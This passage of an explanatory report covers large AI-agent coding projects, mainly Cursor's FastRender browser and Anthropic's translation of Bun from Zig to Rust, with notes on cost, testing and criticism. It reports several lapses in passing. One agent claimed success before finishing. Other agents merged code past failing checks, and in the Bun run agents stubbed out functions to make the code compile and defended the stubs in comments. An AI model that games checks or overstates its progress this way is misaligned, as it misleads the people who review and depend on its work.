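A few weeks before Carlini published his C compiler, Cursor, whose code editor most developers used in METR's first trial, announced a larger and much more disputed project. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026 by the Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes how hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked for close to a week on a web browser named FastRender. Lin wrote that it had over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put it at more than three million lines on X and wrote that the browser "kind of works". His post drew over six million views, according to Goldman (2026), *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Outsiders who downloaded the code found that it did not compile.

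### What a browser has to do

The core of a browser is its engine, which turns the files behind a web page into something people can read and click. The engine reads the page's HTML, the text that holds its content, and builds a tree of elements such as headings and images. It then reads the CSS, the rules for the page's appearance, and works out which rule applies to each element when several conflict. It calculates each element's size and position, a step called layout, and then paints the pixels. Most pages also contain JavaScript, so a browser needs a complete implementation of that programming language. JavaScript code can change the tree at any moment, and the engine then has to redo some of these steps.

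A web browser has to display pages written over the past thirty years, and it runs code written by strangers, so a bug can be a security hole. Rašić (2026), in *AI is building me a web browser*, points out that few engines are in use. Chrome and Edge share Blink, Safari uses WebKit, Firefox uses Gecko, and almost every other browser reuses one of these because building a new engine is so hard.

A browser, though, gives agents advantages that most software lacks. Standards bodies publish detailed specifications, browser makers share large test suites, and Chrome can serve as a reference program. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, his write-up of an interview with Lin, Willison (2026) calls a browser engine an ideal choice for such an experiment because it is very ambitious but well specified, and people can see how well it is working. The agents also checked how well it was working by taking screenshots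 of their browser's output and comparing them with a correct picture.

### Planners, workers and a judge

FastRender began in November 2025 as Lin's side project. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine without JavaScript, then kept prompting it to continue. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor's follow-up from February, Lin recounts that the model lost track of the work and often reported success long before it had finished. Starting several agents by hand worked little better, since they could not communicate.

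Cursor's next attempt gave every agent the same role. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was meant to stop two agents from writing at once, but agents held it too long, failed to release it or wrote without it. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three, because most of them were waiting. Locks worked well enough for Carlini's sixteen agents, probably because each task had its own lock file, so claiming one task did not hold up the other agents.

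Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected any update based on an out-of-date copy. This shortened the queue, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

Separating the roles worked much better. Planner agents study the code and create tasks, and can start sub-planners for particular areas such as CSS. Worker agents each take one task, finish it on their own copy of the code and hand back the result with notes on any concerns or departures from the plan. Workers don't communicate with one another. In the version Lin described in January, a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle started afresh. By February he had removed the judge because the other agents followed instructions to completion well enough. He had also removed an "integrator" that checked and merged all the workers' changes, because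 hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 to a machine. The project accumulated nearly 30,000 commits, which would average fewer than 180 an hour over a whole week. Lin puts the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour, though in the interview he had said thousands.

Once a run had started, nobody could steer it and Lin could only stop it, so the claim that the agents worked for a week without human help is accurate in that sense. But he had built the harness, and he rewrote the instructions between runs in response to what went wrong. When the instructions said to implement the specifications, agents worked in depth on features that few pages use. They paid too little attention to speed until Lin added explicit requirements and enforced time limits.

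### What outsiders found

Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors and 94 warnings. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that the project's automatic checks were failing, that agents had merged pull requests anyway, and that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had not named any version that worked. Lin had never written that the browser worked, but he had shown a video of it and remarked on how difficult browsers are to build, which embedding-shapes thought gave a false impression of success.

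The complaint about the build was correct, and Cursor's later account explains the cause. Lin had found that requiring every commit to compile brought the system to a halt, because many agents would rush to fix the same typo. He therefore let small errors through for other agents to fix soon, and he says the error rate stayed low and steady. That may be a sensible way to run hundreds of agents, but anyone who downloads the code at a random moment will probably get a broken copy. Cursor had not pointed readers to a cleaned-up copy in January. In February Lin concluded that such a project needs one, in the form of a separate "green" branch that an agent regularly cleans up before release.

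Another mistaken criticism was embedding-shapes's guess that the agents had never run the Rust compiler. The log of Lin's demonstration for Willison includes agents running Rust's command for finding compile errors, and Lin reports that hundreds of agents compiling at once overloaded the machines' disks.

Cursor had repaired the build and added instructions by 19 January, five days after the announcement. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed the instructions on a Mac and got a working window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He was impressed, and surprised that something this capable had come so soon. One reader of the commit history suspected that people had made the final repairs by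 hand. Lin wrote only that the agents' work was "almost entirely runnable without human intervention", which does not rule that out.

Early users also complained of slow pages, including one that supposedly took a minute to load. Another user timed a simple page and found FastRender faster than Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, but a browser with fewer features has less to do. In the interview a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN pages were usable but a little slow to appear. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still writing the JavaScript engine. "Kind of works" fairly describes the repaired version when used for reading pages. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it.

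### How much the agents wrote themselves

Truell had said that the rendering engine was "from-scratch", and listed HTML parsing, the CSS cascade (the rules for resolving conflicts), layout, text shaping, painting and a custom JavaScript engine. The code in the repository supports only part of that list:

| Part of the browser | Where the code came from |
|---|---|
| HTML and CSS parsing | libraries from Servo, an engine that Mozilla started |
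| CSS cascade | the agents |
| Layout | the agents for ordinary text, blocks and tables; an adapted library, Taffy, for flexbox and grid |
| Text shaping and painting | established libraries, including HarfBuzz and Skia |
| JavaScript | QuickJS, a borrowed engine, beside an unfinished one that began as a copy of Lin's own parser project |

The use of HarfBuzz and Skia is a weak objection to FastRender, since Ladybird, a new browser with its own engine, uses both. Its use of Taffy and Servo's parsers matters more because they do some of the engine's own work. But critics went too far in calling FastRender a wrapper around Servo, because the agents wrote the cascade and most kinds of layout.

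Lin had not told the agents which libraries to avoid, and one of them added QuickJS instead of waiting for the others to finish the JavaScript engine. Willison compares this to an engineer who gets tired of waiting for another team and borrows a library. Lin calls the borrowed parts an oversight in his instructions, and a later run had a list of banned libraries.

In the same later run, the agents split the code into many self-contained packages. This left the whole project badly broken, but they got it working again within a few days. The change was necessary because, Lin says, the first version had an architecture "unfit to evolve into a full browser". He blames his specification for that. embedding-shapes had said, more rudely, that none of the code was properly engineered, and the two roughly agree on the overall design.

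Lin writes that the agents used trillions of tokens, but he gives no cost. An on-screen counter in his demonstration showed that one group of agents working on CSS had read 12.9 billion tokens and written 0.5 billion in what appears to be 46 hours. That group alone read more than six times as many tokens as Carlini's agents read in two weeks. Commenters estimated costs in the millions of dollars by multiplying "trillions" by list prices. Those estimates are probably too high, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently read.

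### One engineer, one agent, three days

On 27 January embedding-shapes responded to FastRender with a browser of their own. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the hype around FastRender had infuriated them. They set out their rules on Hacker News, where they post as embedding-shape, in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*. They would spend three days in total and use no outside Rust packages, only common operating-system libraries, and the browser had to run on Linux, Windows and macOS. The finished browser had about 20,000 lines of code, including 6,000 for Windows and macOS support.

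The engineer worked with a single Codex agent, also running GPT-5.2. They gave it a file of project requirements and a file of general instructions that they reuse elsewhere. They estimated the cost at about €19, based on three days of a €200 monthly subscription. The same work would have cost far more at API rates.

Willison also loaded his blog in this smaller browser, as he had in FastRender. The smaller browser left out an image and FastRender repeated a quotation mark, but otherwise the page looked mostly right in both. FastRender had 80 times as much code, based on his figure of about 1.6 million lines.

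The two browsers had different goals, however. The small one had no JavaScript engine, while much of FastRender's code was for tests or for features that did not yet work. The small browser also did badly on many other sites, and its maker expected a proper audit to find ten or more serious security flaws. Still, for displaying simple pages, FastRender's extra 1.58 million lines made almost no difference that a user could see.

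Supervision is the obvious explanation, because the engineer could look at the browser at any time and redirect the agent, which Lin's system did not allow. But the engineer also chose a much smaller target and banned dependencies from the start, so the comparison can't separate the effect of good supervision from that of a good specification. The comparison also doesn't measure how much labour the agent saved. The engineer, mostly a web developer, said they could not have written the browser alone because they did not know enough about how programs draw windows on each operating system.

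FastRender had excited Willison because it seemed to be the first case of thousands of agents doing something that could not be done any other way. After the small browser appeared, he told another Hacker News user that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile. He had found it useful to run a few sub-agents on problems that divide easily.

### After FastRender

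By July 2026 Cursor was describing the browser more modestly. Lin (2026) wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". He had moved on to rebuilding the SQLite database in Rust from its documentation alone, a task his old system had struggled with. He ran the old and new systems with the same models and time limit, and scored both on held-out tests. With Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while the old one ran into so much trouble that Cursor paused it before its second hour.

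This is much better evidence than a screenshot, although Cursor ran the test on its own product, and a program that fails a fifth of its tests would count as unsolved on MirrorCode. The effect of scale is also clearer. The models and the time were held equal, and the gain came from better coordination. Lin's team had replaced Git with its own version control system, partly to see where agents' changes collided. One fault the team had to deal with was two planners unknowingly designing the same thing in different ways. Lin also found that a strong model planning for cheap workers gave about the same quality as one model doing everything, at a very different cost.

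The most capable AI-built browser described so far came from a much smaller project. In early October 2026 the programmer Senko Rašić asked Claude to write one, called SWB, in whatever way it liked. After seven weeks it had about 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 lines of tests. Rašić uses it to read websites, mostly to open links without storing cookies. It has its own JavaScript engine but still struggles with complex web applications.

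Rašić gave Claude a list of sites that had to work, such as the BBC and Wikipedia, and banned it from copying code from other browsers or using their engines. Claude could run tests in Chromium and imitate the results. On one BBC page, all 2,745 elements are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. The work used the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription, and Rašić estimates it would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at API rates.

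In the first few days, Claude ran many agents in parallel. They edited the same files, spent most of their effort on conflicts and used up tokens very fast. Rašić then told Claude to finish one feature at a time, with one agent at a time, and the project has gone smoothly since. Rašić gave Claude almost no other direction, and answered its technical questions by telling it to do whatever it recommended.

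SWB casts some doubt on the idea that an agent needs an expert beside it. Rašić doesn't read Rust, has never looked at the code, and has seen no maintenance problems so far. The project did have a clear list of goals, a reference browser and an orderly way of working. Its main model, Claude Opus 5.5, was also newer than anything Cursor had in January. Seven weeks is a short time to judge maintenance, and it is risky to open unknown links in a browser whose owner can't review its code.

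### Engines built by human teams

SWB is about the same size as an early version of Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla began in 2012. By 2015, after about three years of work, Servo had over 400,000 lines of code and could display many pages. The comparison is imperfect because Servo's developers were also inventing ways for an engine to use several processor cores at once, in a language that was still changing, and because line counts from agents and people aren't directly comparable.

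Servo has since become dependable enough for other programs to build on. Its team released it as a library in 2026. Willison had Claude Code build a screenshot tool with it, and the tool reproduced the Hacker News front page accurately. Servo's developers have reported that it passes more than 1.7 million checks in the browser makers' shared tests, 92.7% of those they run. Cursor gave no such score for FastRender in its January and February posts.

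A human-led team also builds Ladybird, which grew out of a hobby operating system and depends on sponsors. One month's additions included video on Twitch, a JavaScript debugger and a new system for applying styles (Ladybird, 2026). The first alpha release came out on 23 November 2026. In *Ladybird’s first alpha release*, Willison (2026) found that the browser felt fast, that most sites worked and that it could run a video converter inside a page.

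| Browser | Who wrote it | Time | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastRender | up to 2,000 agents at once | about a week for most of the commits | display many pages with visible faults, JavaScript off |
| The one-engineer browser | one engineer and one agent | three days | display simple pages, no JavaScript |
| SWB | Claude, one feature at a time | seven weeks | display the sites its owner reads, basic JavaScript |
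| Ladybird | a human-led team | several years | run most sites, including demanding applications |

Ladybird also runs its tabs in separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart so that a malicious page can't easily reach the others. The README for wilsonzlin's *FastRender* lists the same kind of design among its goals. A Servo developer who read FastRender's code in January found that its storage for websites' data relied on one shared in-memory database object, which separate processes would not be able to use. He thought an agent could easily fix that, but only if someone who knew how a browser should fit together told it to.

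## The translation of Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, agents rewrote Bun, a widely used program, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Unlike the agents behind FastRender, which had to work out how a browser fits together, they started with an existing design. They could read the original source code throughout, and a large test suite already described how the program should behave.

The Bun translation is the most fully documented AI-led change to software that many people depend on. The engineer in charge published a long account, and the code and its history are public. But he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model that did the work, so his figures need checking.

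A lot of server software uses JavaScript, which needs a program called a runtime to run outside a browser. Node.js is the established runtime, and Bun is meant as a drop-in replacement that also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for the web. Jarred Sumner started Bun in 2021 and wrote the first version alone in a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025.

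### Why change language

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, writing code to request it and free it. If a program frees memory too early, a later step reads or overwrites data that now belongs to something else (a use-after-free). Freeing it twice can crash the program, and never freeing it is a leak. JavaScript manages memory automatically, with a garbage collector. Bun has to combine the two systems, and Sumner lists 13 bugs fixed in a single version, mostly crashes and leaks of these kinds.

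Zig programmers write the clean-up command at each place that needs it, and can forget to. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. It adds the clean-up itself and rejects code that uses memory after its release. The compiler drops some of these checks in code marked "unsafe", which Bun can't avoid altogether because it relies on large libraries written in C and C++.

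The team had started to set strict rules for writing Zig and enforce them in code review. Sumner disliked this approach because it would make the code clumsier without giving Rust's guarantees. He estimated that rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the codebase about a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. So he decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do the rewrite, though he did not expect it to work.

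He decided that the agents would translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs a lot of temporary code to join the old and new parts. They would also translate mechanically, keeping the structure of the Zig code even where a Rust programmer would have written something different, so that the team would still recognise its own program. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and check Bun from the outside, so the same tests worked for both versions.

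### From a porting guide to a merge

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the Zig code into Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide, which was 600 lines long according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Under the guide, agents could not use Rust's usual libraries for files and networks, since Bun has its own code for these, and they had to leave a note wherever Rust's rules forced them to rearrange code.

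Rust also requires information about how long each piece of memory has to last, which the Zig code mostly left unstated. For every field of every data structure, agents traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime, and two other agents checked each proposal. The results went into a table for later agents. Sumner read over the guide and the table himself.

Sumner then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated a file, two others checked the result against the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. He used this pattern for nearly everything that followed, running it through a Claude Code feature that starts many agents and works through a list of tasks.

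The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents were sharing one copy of the code, and one of them ran a Git command that set aside everyone's uncommitted changes. Another agent restored a set of changes, and a further command threw changes away, so the agents were undoing each other's work. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions so that agents could use Git only to commit particular files and could not run the compiler or any other slow command. That worked but was too slow, so he set up four copies of the code with 16 agents on each, 64 in all. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of that code had been run yet.

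The next stage began with about 16,000 compiler errors. Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit, but Sumner wanted roughly 100 separate Rust packages so that later changes would compile faster. Packages can't depend on one another in a circle, so agents first had to move code to break the circles, after which the errors appeared. The errors were easy to divide up, like the failing tests that let Carlini's agents work on separate problems. The workflow ran the compiler on one package at a time, sorted the errors by file and handed them out to agents.

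When told to get all the packages to compile, the agents replaced difficult functions with stubs, empty placeholders that compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments defending these workarounds. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped a few hours later. Throughout the translation, he changed the instructions that produced bad code rather than correcting the code by hand.

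Once the program compiled, agents got it to print its version number, then to run one command after another, and finally to run its tests. Some of those tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the resources each test run could use, but the machine still crashed several times. The last stage ran on the servers that test every change to Bun on six combinations of operating system and processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. All the Linux tests passed a day and a half later, and the Windows tests passed last.

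devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that on 9 May, with 99.8% of the tests passing, Sumner still said there was a "very high chance" that he would throw the code away. On 14 May every test passed. He checked that the tests were really running and that none had been skipped, tried some commands by hand and merged a change that added just over a million lines.

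The time each stage took, mostly as The Pragmatic Engineer gives it, was roughly as follows:

| Stage | Time | What checked the work |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion behind the porting guide | 3 hours | reviewing agents and Sumner |
| Fixing problems with the full run | 1 day | Sumner |
| Translating the files | 2 days | two reviewing agents per change |
| Compiler errors | 12 hours | the Rust compiler and reviewing agents |
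| Tests on one machine | 2 days | the test suite and reviewing agents |
| Tests on all platforms | 3 days | the test suite |

Agents wrote the first Rust version in about two of the 11 days and spent most of the remaining time making it compile and pass its tests.

### Review by separate agents

On a human team, someone other than the author usually reviews a change, since authors want their work merged and may overlook its faults. Sumner thinks the same is true of a model. His reviewing agents were also Claude, but each started a new session without the writer's reasoning. They only looked for what was wrong with the change and did not write fixes.

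One of Sumner's examples involves a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. To close a pipe, Bun calls a library that keeps the pipe's memory address, uses it again a moment later and then releases the memory. In the Rust translation, the variable holding the pipe expired straight after the call, so Rust would have released the memory automatically. The library would then have used memory that no longer belonged to it and released it a second time. The code compiled and looked right, but a reviewing agent spotted the problem, and the fix was to tell Rust not to release that memory. Rust's automatic clean-up was the main reason for the translation, but here it would have caused the kind of bug that Sumner wanted to get rid of.

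Every writing agent in Bun's workflow had its own reviewers, which avoided a bottleneck that Cursor had run into. Cursor dropped its checking agent because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. The drawback of Bun's approach is that many of the agents wrote no code. In the loops that fixed compiler errors, two of every four agents only reviewed, while one wrote the fix and one applied the corrections.

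It is hard to say how much the reviewers contributed. Sumner gives convincing examples but no count of what they caught or missed, and nobody ran the same translation without them. The reviewers were also the same model as the writers, so they probably had some of the same blind spots. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and checked whether the reviewers were catching the differences. But he can't have read it all in 11 days, because a million lines would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten lines a minute.

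### What it cost and how much time it saved

Before the merge, the agents read 5.9 billion tokens of new text, re-read 72 billion from a cache at a lower price and wrote 690 million. That comes to about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic's own cost was lower because it sells its models at a profit, and Willison notes that its employees don't pay for tokens. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's time and the test servers.

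Three engineers working 40 hours a week for a year put in 6,240 hours. At the $100 an hour used earlier for gotree, they would cost $624,000, or 3.8 times the API bill. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, called the $165,000 bill "an incredible deal" because no group of engineers could have done the work in 11 days for that sum. He added that Fable does best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

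The calendar saving depends on which date counts as the end of the project. The project started on 3 May, and the code was merged 11 days later. A year is about 33 times as long as that. But Sumner did not think the merged code was ready to release. The first stable version in Rust, Bun 1.4.0, came out on 20 August, 109 days after the start, which reduces the ratio to about 3.3.

The speed-up for the translation alone, carried as far as a release, is probably between these two ratios. The human year is Sumner's estimate, and he compares it with the date on which all the tests passed. If the three engineers would also have needed several months after that to prepare a release, 33 is the better figure. If the year included the release, 3.3 is closer, but it includes a lot of work unrelated to the translation. Between the merge and the release, the team fixed many old bugs and added several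 features to Bun, including a working version of Node.js's interactive shell and support for Node.js's tracing system.

The estimate might also be wrong. Sumner knew the code better than anyone, but rewrites are notorious for overrunning. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a typical one that engineers expect to take nine months and that ends up taking more than two years, because the old program keeps changing while they copy it. Changing the estimate changes both ratios in proportion:

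| Time by hand | Speed-up to the merge | Speed-up to the stable release |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17 | 1.7 |
| 1 year (Sumner's estimate) | 33 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 66 | 6.7 |

The saving before the merge looks even larger when measured in labour, because one engineer supervised for 11 days in place of three working for a year, a ratio of about 100. After the merge, other members of the team and other Anthropic employees also worked on the Rust version. Without their hours, any labour ratio up to the release is a guess.

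Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time. That makes the rewrite at least partly what METR calls a Cadillac task.

### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that reads the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. One involved an assertion, a line that states what should be true at that point and stops the program if it isn't. In simplified form, the Zig version and its translation looked like this:

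```
assert(graph.add(file) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(graph.add(file) == expected);   // Rust
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks that it landed in the expected position. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program runs the code inside the brackets, which adds the file, before calling the function. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs that code only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. In release builds, which users get, the compiler removes the whole line, so the file is never added.

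So the file was never added to the list. Bun uses that list to update a web page in the browser while its developer edits the code, and this feature broke for some projects built with the React library. The bug did not appear in debug builds. An agent comparing the two lines would see the same words in the same order, which probably explains why the reviewers missed it.

Another regression came from an unfinished piece of translation. Bun stores long file names in a list made of blocks. An agent had set the block size to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real value, which was 2,048 in the original. The later phase never did, so the limit fell from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and some real projects reached it. Reaching the limit also triggered a counting mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. A check in the Rust version then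 stopped the program. The old Linux and macOS builds had no such check and would have written past the end of the list, silently corrupting memory, which is usually more dangerous than a crash.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley created Zig, and Bun was probably its best-known user. The day after Sumner's account appeared, Kelley conceded in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that he had not believed AI could do the translation. He disputed most of Sumner's claims about its benefits.

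Sumner presents the test suite as a large part of the reason for trusting a million lines of code that no person had fully reviewed. But the same suite had tested the Zig version, which was full of the bugs that led to the rewrite. Kelley's main objection is to relying on these tests for the new code when they had failed to catch those bugs.

Part of the answer is that the tests only had to show that the new program does what the old one did, and a suite with a million checks is well suited to that even if it missed some old faults. For the memory bugs, Sumner relied mainly on Rust's compiler, which rejects much of the code that causes them. Kelley's objection does hold for new mistakes in code that the tests don't reach, such as the 19 regressions. A thorough human review might have caught some of them, but it would have taken much of the time that the agents saved.

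The compiler's protection is also incomplete. In July about 4% of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks, where a mistake can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, sees the number of these blocks as a sign that the rewrite has not delivered the memory safety it was meant to provide. Sumner replies that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a call into a C library, and that the share of unsafe code should fall as the team tidies up the translation. Programmers can at least search for the unsafe blocks, where the remaining risk is concentrated, and Zig has no equivalent label.

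Kelley also objects that Sumner offers a false choice between a style guide and a new language. He thinks teams get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them. He points to TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig whose engineers spent that time, and says Bun hurried from one feature to the next. This is a fair criticism of Bun's past, but it does not show that the same effort would have removed more bugs in Zig than in Rust.

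Kelley's case is stronger on some of the claimed improvements. Sumner reports that Bun became 2% to 5% faster, and credits a build step that optimises the Rust and C++ code together. Kelley says Zig has offered that step for as long as Bun has existed. The program file also shrank, by 4 to 7 megabytes at first, which Sumner attributes largely to Bun's overuse of a Zig feature that generates code at compile time. Kelley says he had warned the team about this for years. Bun could probably have made both gains without a rewrite.

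Fixing memory leaks more plausibly depended on Rust. In the Zig version, each call to Bun's bundler leaked about 3 megabytes, and after 2,000 calls the program was using 6.7 gigabytes. The Rust version levelled off at about 0.6 gigabytes. Sumner says the team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but did not merge the fix because, without automatic clean-up, they could not be confident it was correct.

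The two men also disagree about how Bun tested its Zig code. Sumner writes that Bun was already testing it around the clock with Fuzzilli, which generates random JavaScript programs, but Kelley says the team told him in calls that it did no testing of that kind. The calls may have taken place before the testing began. Kelley also complains that Sumner doesn't say how long the Rust version takes to compile. The Zig compiler, which is about as large as Bun was, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild after a small edit. Compile time matters less to users than to the people who maintain the program.

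Kelley is not neutral. Bun stopped giving Zig's foundation $60,000 a year after the acquisition, and he had come to see the project as an embarrassment to the language. Sumner has the opposite interest. A better test comes from Prisma, an outside company that runs customers' programs on Bun and had a script that made Bun leak memory. On the last Zig version, memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, and in a longer run it kept climbing until the system killed the program. On a test build of the Rust version, the same script ran for 4,096 rounds and memory use peaked at about 118 megabytes. A database fault that used to freeze Prisma's servers after a pause also went away. The new build was better for Prisma, but the team had also been fixing bugs since the merge, so the change of language may not account for all of the improvement.

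### Fourteen weeks without a release

The last Zig version came out on 12 May, two days before the merge, and the next stable version took 14 weeks. In the meantime, users could install a test build, but those who wanted a stable version got no fixes. Bun had last gone a whole calendar month without a release in November 2022, during a six-week gap, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026).

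The team repeatedly missed its announced dates for version 1.4, which shipped about six weeks after the first one. On 24 June Sumner said it would ship on 7 July. On 7 August he said it still needed one more change. On 15 August the team postponed it to the following Monday, and that Monday Sumner promised it for the next day. Piirainen, who had moved all his own development to Bun, collected the announcements along with sarcastic replies from users, one of whom was switching to another language.

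Part of the delay was spent on checking. Agents carried out 11 rounds of security review after the merge, and the team set up constant random testing of all the parts of Bun that read files and code. By July these tests had run 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. A digest of the project's changes, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), counts 36 security issues patched in the week of the merge alone. One Claude session continuously compared the new version's output with that of the last Zig version and of Node.js. Using the old Bun as a reference extends the checking to behaviour that no test describes.

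Meanwhile the backlog of unmerged changes grew. On 9 July an automated account called robobun, which submits changes written by Claude, had 1,277 pull requests open. Eighteen days later it had 2,475, an increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August Piirainen counted over 5,000 open pull requests in the whole project, compared with 441 for React. In the preceding month robobun had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Lockwood calculated that testing robobun's backlog one change at a time would take the servers 86 days. This estimate is crude because servers can test changes side by side and many of the proposals may be duplicates or out of date. Still, agents propose changes much faster than the people responsible for Bun can decide which ones they want. Anthropic has described the same bottleneck in its own code review.

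Lockwood also doubts that $165,000 covers the whole cost, since Claude and Anthropic employees kept working on the code after the merge. He supposes that spending continued at $10,000 a day, which would have brought the total close to $800,000 by late July. The daily figure is a guess, and much of the later work was on new features. But if it were roughly right, the AI bill alone would exceed the $624,000 that three engineers would have cost for a year. He adds that Bun's team never claimed that $165,000 had paid for a finished product.

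### Since the release

The most demanding early user was Anthropic, whose Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, two months before the stable release. Claude Code started about 10% faster on Linux, but Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Claude Code is widely used, so its continued operation on the new Bun is good evidence that the translation works, though Anthropic had strong reasons to make it work and could get any problem fixed quickly. Prisma also launched a public test of its hosting service on the Rust version.

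According to the release notes by Bun (2026), version 1.4 fixed over 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests than version 1.3 had. Both counts start from version 1.3.0, months before the translation, so they don't measure the effect of Rust alone. Servers running on Bun used 13% to 48% less memory than before, but Bun (2026) attributes much of the saving to a different system for allocating memory, including inside the JavaScript engine, a C++ component that the agents did not translate. Version 1.4.1 followed two weeks later with 202 more fixes and further memory savings, as Bun (2026) reports. After a period of load and three idle minutes, a server built with the Next.js framework held 1,303 megabytes of memory on the last Zig version, 222 on version 1.4.0 and 142 on version 1.4.1.

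Upgrading does break some programs. エンジニアノート's *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese engineer's log, records four breakages on moving two small projects from the last Zig version to version 1.4.4:

- Bun no longer has a web-server function called `writeHeader`, and programs have to call `writeHead` instead.
- Reading from a paused stream of data returns one piece at a time, where it used to return everything waiting. A program that reads only once now loses data.
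- Text that comes from a C library no longer carries its memory address with it, so a program that needs the address to release the memory has to save it separately.
- Bun refuses to start if its settings file contains text without quotation marks, which it used to accept.

Each took only a small edit to fix, and none looks like a translation error. Bun dropped `writeHeader` because it now imitates Node.js 26, and the stricter settings file was also deliberate. But the first Rust release combined the translation with changes in behaviour, which makes it harder to tell from outside how faithful the translation was.

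Some people prefer the old code. In July a programmer released *Cruller* (2026), a copy of Bun's last Zig version, cut down to the parts needed to run finished server programs and updated to a newer version of Zig.

Bun's team has continued to translate software. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced 166 more fixes and a new command that checks TypeScript programs for errors. The command is a port of the official checker, which is written in Go. Bun reports that the port runs 3 to 6.4 times as fast and passes all 51,210 official tests. Sumner wrote that passing those tests was not enough for a program this complex, so the team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the two checkers' errors by file, line, column and error code.

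## Game decompilation and formal proof projects

Tests missed Bun's regressions because no test suite covers everything a program does. A machine can check the finished work almost completely in two kinds of expert project. Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games can compare their version with the original byte for byte, and mathematicians can have a program check every step of a proof. Both kinds of work used to take skilled people years, but in 2026 agents began to do large parts of them in days or weeks.

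### Matching decompilation

Players get a game as machine code, without its source code. Decompilation means writing new source code that does what the machine code does. *Matching* decompilation also requires the new code to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original.

Volunteers decompile a game one function (a named piece of a program that does one job) at a time. They read the function's machine code as assembly language and write C code that might have produced it. They then compile their C code and compare the result with the original, instruction by instruction. A match usually requires the original compiler, assembler and settings, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of decomp.me, a site where people work on decompilation together.

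Decompiled code can play identically to the original game and still fail to match its bytes. For example, if a programmer declares two variables in the opposite order, the compiler may put them in different registers. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes small teams spending hours adjusting a single function to make it match.

*Mizuchi*, a tool described in *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, automates matching decompilation. It collects the definitions that a function depends on, and a conventional decompiler writes a first draft in C. Mizuchi then compiles the draft and uses the program objdiff to compare the result with the original compiled code. Another program rearranges the C code in search of a closer match, and Claude also works on the function.

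This suits agents because they get an exact answer each time without a person grading the work. It is also a stronger check than MirrorCode's, which compares what two programs print for a chosen set of inputs. If the whole program is identical to the original, it behaves identically on every input, bugs included.

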